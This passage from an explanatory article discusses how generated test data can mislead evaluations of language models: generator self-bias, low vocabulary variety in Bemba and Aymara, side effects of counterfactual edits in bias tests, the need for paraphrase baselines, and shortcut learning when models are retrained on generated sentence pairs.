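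The researchers then had GPT-4.1 list several everyday expectations for each role and describe situations of differing urgency. Three of them reviewed every set and kept it only if all three agreed. In one story, a judge has to choose between reading a new court ruling and attending his daughter's open class, and GPT-4.1 put the role of father first. Across the dataset, its choice between the same two roles varied more from story to story than it had in the first drafts. A tester who had kept those drafts might have concluded that GPT-4.1 nearly always puts a judge's duties first.

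Generated texts differ from real ones in wording as well. Based on word counts from Rahmani and colleagues, real search queries averaged 5.8 words and generated ones 8.6. The word "how" appeared 13 times in the 51 real queries but three times in the 31 generated ones. Testing on the generated queries would therefore overrate a search engine that handles full, careful phrases well but terse questions poorly.

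The gap is wider in languages for which a generator had less training data. Xu and colleagues found that all three models used a less varied vocabulary in Bemba and Aymara than human writers did. Each model's texts also resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's, the same short sequence of words appeared at least ten times. This happened in none of Claude's texts.

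More varied texts reduced self-bias, but not by much. When the same model wrote and graded the texts, self-bias fell from 0.400 of a place on Gemini's 50 most repetitive texts to 0.250 on its 50 most varied ones. The same comparison showed a drop from 0.685 to 0.600 for Claude and from 0.280 to 0.265 for GPT-4.1. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias was always below 0.15. A generator that gives fair results in English may therefore be a poor choice for testing in another language.

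Edits can be repetitive too. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* reports that generators sometimes only added a word such as "not" where the sentence needed a deeper change. A test set full of such edits mostly measures how the target model handles simple negation.

Asking a generator for a test and its answer together can also make the test easier. In Xu and colleagues' default setup, the generator wrote each text along with its own translation. When it wrote only the text, the tested systems' translations had more errors, as measured by MetricX. For Gemini's Bemba texts, the average error score was 8.5 when Gemini wrote only the text and 2.7 when it also wrote a translation, though the difference was much smaller for GPT-4.1 and Claude. The generators may have avoided texts that they could not confidently translate. Testers can reduce this risk by requesting the test inputs first and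 the answers separately, although self-bias remained even then.

To find gaps in the generated texts, a tester needs something to compare them with. *SynAE* (2026) proposes measures of whether tests for AI agents that use software tools are valid, how closely they match real data and how varied they are. For a text classifier, a tester could start by comparing length, topic, dialect and spelling mistakes. A random sample of 300 real messages has a 95% chance of including at least one example of anything that makes up 1% of the traffic. If the sample contains messages that mix two languages and the generated set has none, the tester can add some.

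Commissioned human tests are useful when real messages are private or do not exist yet, but human writers have habits too, as the accidental patterns in SNLI show. A much lower score on the human set is a reason to look for missing cases in the generated one. Similar scores are weaker evidence, because both sets may lack the same cases.

### Edits that change more than they should

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending out pairs of CVs that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, have language models write the CVs, so that a company can repeat the test whenever it updates the software that ranks applicants. They warn that a generator asked to add a sign of age or disability may also make the applicant seem more or less qualified. If the applicant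 then drops in the ranking, nobody can tell which change caused it.

Changing a text's tone can have large side effects. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025), texts that Llama 3 8B edited to be more "humorous" came out as more "offensive" than a control text in 99% of comparisons. Editing for "enthusiastic" made texts more "heavy-handed" in 84%. The researchers list these pairs as failures, so the percentages don't show how common such side effects are. But they show that an edit can achieve its stated aim and still spoil a comparison by changing another quality of the text.

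Unintended differences between prompts can also correlate with the groups that a test compares. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) documents such differences in a set of prompts for measuring demographic bias. The prompts describe 60-year-old military recruits as "young", "not young", "older" or "elderly" depending on their race and gender. An unfinished "a(n)" remains in 27% of the prompts about men, 33% of those about women and 47% of those about non-binary people. A target model that reacts to the word "elderly" or to careless writing could therefore appear to discriminate by race or gender.

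The first safeguard is to limit what the generator may change. The editing prompt in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) instructs the generator to rewrite only the clause that states the property in question. The prompt also covers phrases that state two properties at once. In "Person 1 is a gay man", the generator should replace "gay man" with "gay woman" to change the gender, or with "straight man" to change the sexual orientation. This works well when each property has its own clause, as in that dataset, but an ordinary CV may suggest a person's age through dozens of details.

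Yashwant and colleagues generate CVs in two steps. The generator first writes a CV with no clues to identity, which fixes the qualifications, and then adds one characteristic at a time. It could still change the qualifications in the second step despite being told not to, so the tester needs to check the result.

Programs can do some of this checking. For *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus edited the gender of people in texts about attorneys and paralegals, and also removed the names of their professions. A program then checked five things:

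- The text had changed.
- No word for the profession remained.
- The gender markers it detected matched the requested edit.
- The new text was between 0.75 and 1.30 times as long as the original.
- The generator had not slipped in a substitute job title.

These checks catch failed and careless edits, but they would miss many changes in tone. If the generator turned "he argued forcefully" into "she argued politely", the text could pass all five. A person comparing both versions and listing every difference would notice the new adverb. A tester could have people do this for a sample of edits, then add an automatic check for any unwanted change that keeps appearing.

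Language models sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes, so even a perfect edit needs a baseline. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that swapping the gender of patients in short medical cases changed the diagnosis at nearly the same rate as neutral paraphrasing. If 14 of 100 answers change after a gender swap and 13 change after a neutral paraphrase, little of the change can be attributed to gender.

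However, equal rates of changed diagnoses do not rule out bias. Paraphrases may make some diagnoses more serious and others less so, while gender swaps consistently make them less serious. A tester should therefore compare the direction of the changes as well as their number. The paraphrases should also alter about as many words as the swaps do, because changing more words may by itself change more diagnoses.

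Yashwant and colleagues' demonstration also shows the need for a baseline. They tried their method on 100 invented candidates for five jobs. One of the borderline warnings in their audit came from the neutral version of the CVs, to which the generator had added no characteristic.

### From a biased test to a biased model

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' warning also applies after the test, when a developer trains the target on generated texts to correct its weaknesses. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested whether such training makes an existing weakness worse. They studied a known shortcut in natural language inference, the assumption that a second sentence follows from the first if it uses only words from the first. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" share all their words, but neither follows from the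 other.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on a standard collection of sentence pairs and had it generate 1.8 million more. Among pairs whose second sentence was supposed to follow from the first, the second sentence used only words from the first in 3.9% of the generated pairs, compared with 1.6% of the originals. But assuming that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first was hardly more reliable in the generated data, where it was correct for 92% of such pairs, compared with 90% in the originals.

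Zhang and Pavlick then took six versions of a Llama 2 classifier, trained on 0 to 391,722 of the original pairs, and trained each further on up to 73,080 generated pairs. They expected the classifiers to improve on ordinary pairs and get worse on HANS, a test set designed to expose the shortcut. Only the version that had started with 20,000 pairs clearly followed this pattern. The version with the most training also lost accuracy on HANS, but without a steady trend. In most cases, further training on original pairs helped more or did less harm than training on generated ones.

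When the researchers deliberately chose only generated pairs in which the shortcut worked, accuracy on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails dropped towards zero. Unfiltered generated data had been far less harmful.

Developers who retrain a target on its reported failures are using a selected set of test cases in which wrong labels are especially common. If a generator regularly mislabels double negatives, for example, many of the reported failures will be double negatives that the target had handled correctly, and retraining would teach it the generator's mistake. Developers can guard against this by checking the labels before retraining and setting aside hand-labelled double negatives to test the target afterwards.
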